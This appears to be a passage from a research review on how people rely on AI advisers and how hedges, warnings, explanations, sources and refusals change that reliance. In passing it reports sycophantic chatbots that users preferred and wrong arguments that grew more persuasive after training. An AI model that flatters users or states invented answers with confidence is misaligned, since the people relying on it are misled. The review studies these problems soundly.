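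In the third version, the researchers used the right answers to place hedges on about half of the errors and on nothing else. People accepted 34 per cent of the hedged errors, down from 59 per cent with the description alone. They accepted 74 per cent of right choices, down from 79 per cent, which was not a significant change. They did about as well as people who could see the board.

No real adviser knows exactly which of its answers are wrong. In the fourth version, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's uncertainty passed a threshold, and 69 per cent of these hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57 to 41 per cent, which was not a significant drop. The hedges also led people to reject good choices. Acceptance of right choices that were hedged by mistake fell from 87 to 49 per cent, though the researchers did not test this drop separately.

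The 69 per cent is close to what chance would produce. About 64 per cent of the AI's choices were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on errors about that often. On the turns used in this study, the AI's reported uncertainty was no better than guessing at separating right choices from wrong ones. The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly useless ones. An adviser trained with RLCR would probably fall somewhere in between, but nobody has tested how people would respond to it. The participants were also judging recordings with nothing at stake, and none of them was seeking advice.

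### Wording, language and display

People in different places read the same words differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated Zhou and colleagues' test with bilingual speakers. In the test, people see only the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard geography question and choose whether to rely on it. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people answered half the questions in that language and half in English. The researchers also prompted models from 2024 to express confidence or doubt in their answers to exam questions, and counted how often strongly worded answers were wrong.

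| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the wording is strong. It combines rates from two different sets of questions and assumes that people can't recognise the errors, so it is only a rough guide.

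GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, as Japanese speakers often do. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. A developer that tuned its hedges on English speakers would therefore give Japanese users too little warning, even if it translated every word correctly.

How an interface displays uncertainty also affects how people use the AI. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words and word fragments made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Explaining the uncertainty may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident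 in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explanations of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Users may be able to correct for an adviser whose confidence is inaccurate. Li and Steyvers, in *Learning to Trust* (2026), found that people who repeatedly saw an AI's stated confidence and how its answers turned out learned to reinterpret that confidence. If an adviser is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims 90 per cent confidence, an experienced user can treat 90 as 70. But this depends on feedback, which people asking about pensions or quarrels rarely get.

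### Blanket warnings

Many chatbots carry a notice saying they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. It could improve decisions only by prompting people to check more carefully.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger version of such a warning on 131 people. Participants classified geometric shapes, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then in a second session with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but fallible. They also told half the participants that human intuition is useful for spotting its errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The advice was about 90 per cent accurate at first, fell in steps to 45 per cent, and then recovered.

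The warning had almost no effect on behaviour. People who received it accepted 44 per cent of the wrong advice and 85 per cent of the right advice, compared with 46 and 86 per cent for those who did not. On a measure that accounted for how well each person had done alone, the warned group benefited slightly less from right advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the four sub-experiments pointed towards a benefit.

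Participants did notice the errors. Their trust ratings fell as the advice got worse and stayed low after it recovered, yet they performed as well with the recovered advice as they had at the start. Peters and Scharlau acknowledge that the task involved little risk and that they didn't check whether participants could recognise bad advice. Telling people to look for bad advice doesn't help if they can't recognise it.

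Other evidence on disclaimers is mixed. Peters and Scharlau cite two experiments. In one, by Metzger and colleagues, a notice before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. In the other, by Bo and colleagues, a notice that stayed on screen reduced overreliance. A constant reminder may work better than one that users read once and forget.

### Explanations, sources and time to think

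If an adviser can't reliably say which answers are doubtful, it can at least give users something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

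Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the terms of Schemmer and colleagues, explanations seem to raise RAIR but lower RSR, while sources may raise both. Each also made people more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Links help only if people open them and the pages are relevant, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on them.

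People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when there was no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and training may remove this clue. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the wrong arguments were more consistent after RLHF. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight inconsistencies for the user, but a system would have to find them first.

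Another approach is to slow people down. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which added friction changed how much people relied on AI. But Spillner and colleagues found that participants accepted wrong advice more often when asked to decide before seeing the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason had better results when their AI gave reasons for doubt only when trust was high. Prompts to think seem to work best when they are selective and give people something specific to think about.

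### Whether users want a candid adviser

The commercial objection is that a company that trains its chatbot to admit doubt will lose customers to one that doesn't. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They had 599 people rate 18 responses each from an AI that never, occasionally or often declined to answer. When it did answer, some answers were right and others were invented. People were most satisfied with right answers. They preferred invented answers to refusals, even though they rated the invented ones as less accurate than the right ones.

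People also did not consider the AI's answers more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer than when it never did. Giving a reason for declining, such as conflicting information, made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. Training on satisfaction ratings would therefore discourage refusals, just as RLHF already discourages hedging.

These were ratings of general questions, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the raters. A refusal is also the least helpful way to express doubt. A doctor who says "probably a strained muscle, but come back if it hasn't improved in a week" admits uncertainty and still tells the patient what to do. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and task performance than low or overconfident expressions. Evidence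 on the common hedge "I'm not sure, but..." is less clear. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment, such hedges made people's own answers more accurate but reduced their confidence in the AI and their willingness to act on its answers. Poelitz and colleagues describe the same experiment as finding no gain in accuracy.

Studies of agreeable chatbots support the objection less than they may seem to. The accuracy-first version that Naveed and Fain tested received lower trust ratings, but it disagreed with people rather than expressing uncertainty. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people chose the sycophantic adviser out of three, whatever the topic and whichever adviser they had tried first. Both studies suggest that users dislike some kinds of honesty, but neither measured how users respond to doubt. A choice made after three short conversations also can't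 show which adviser people would still be using a year later, after some of its advice had failed.

If companies let each user decide how much doubt to see, the users who most need to see it may choose to hide it. *Why Bother Me Again?*, which is about adapting AI agents to personal preferences, predicts that people who strongly want definite answers will prefer uncertainty to be hidden. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people with this trait were also worse at distinguishing right answers from invented ones.

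A company can also act on a model's doubts without showing them to the user. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to their most cautious model first, then to a less cautious one if it declined to answer. This combination answered 90 per cent of the problems correctly, slightly more than the model that never declined, and needed an average of only 1.58 attempts per problem. A pension provider could similarly send the questions its chatbot declines to a human adviser. This would cost more than letting the chatbot guess, but a provider that has to compensate customers for bad advice has more reason to pay for it than a company offering a free chatbot.
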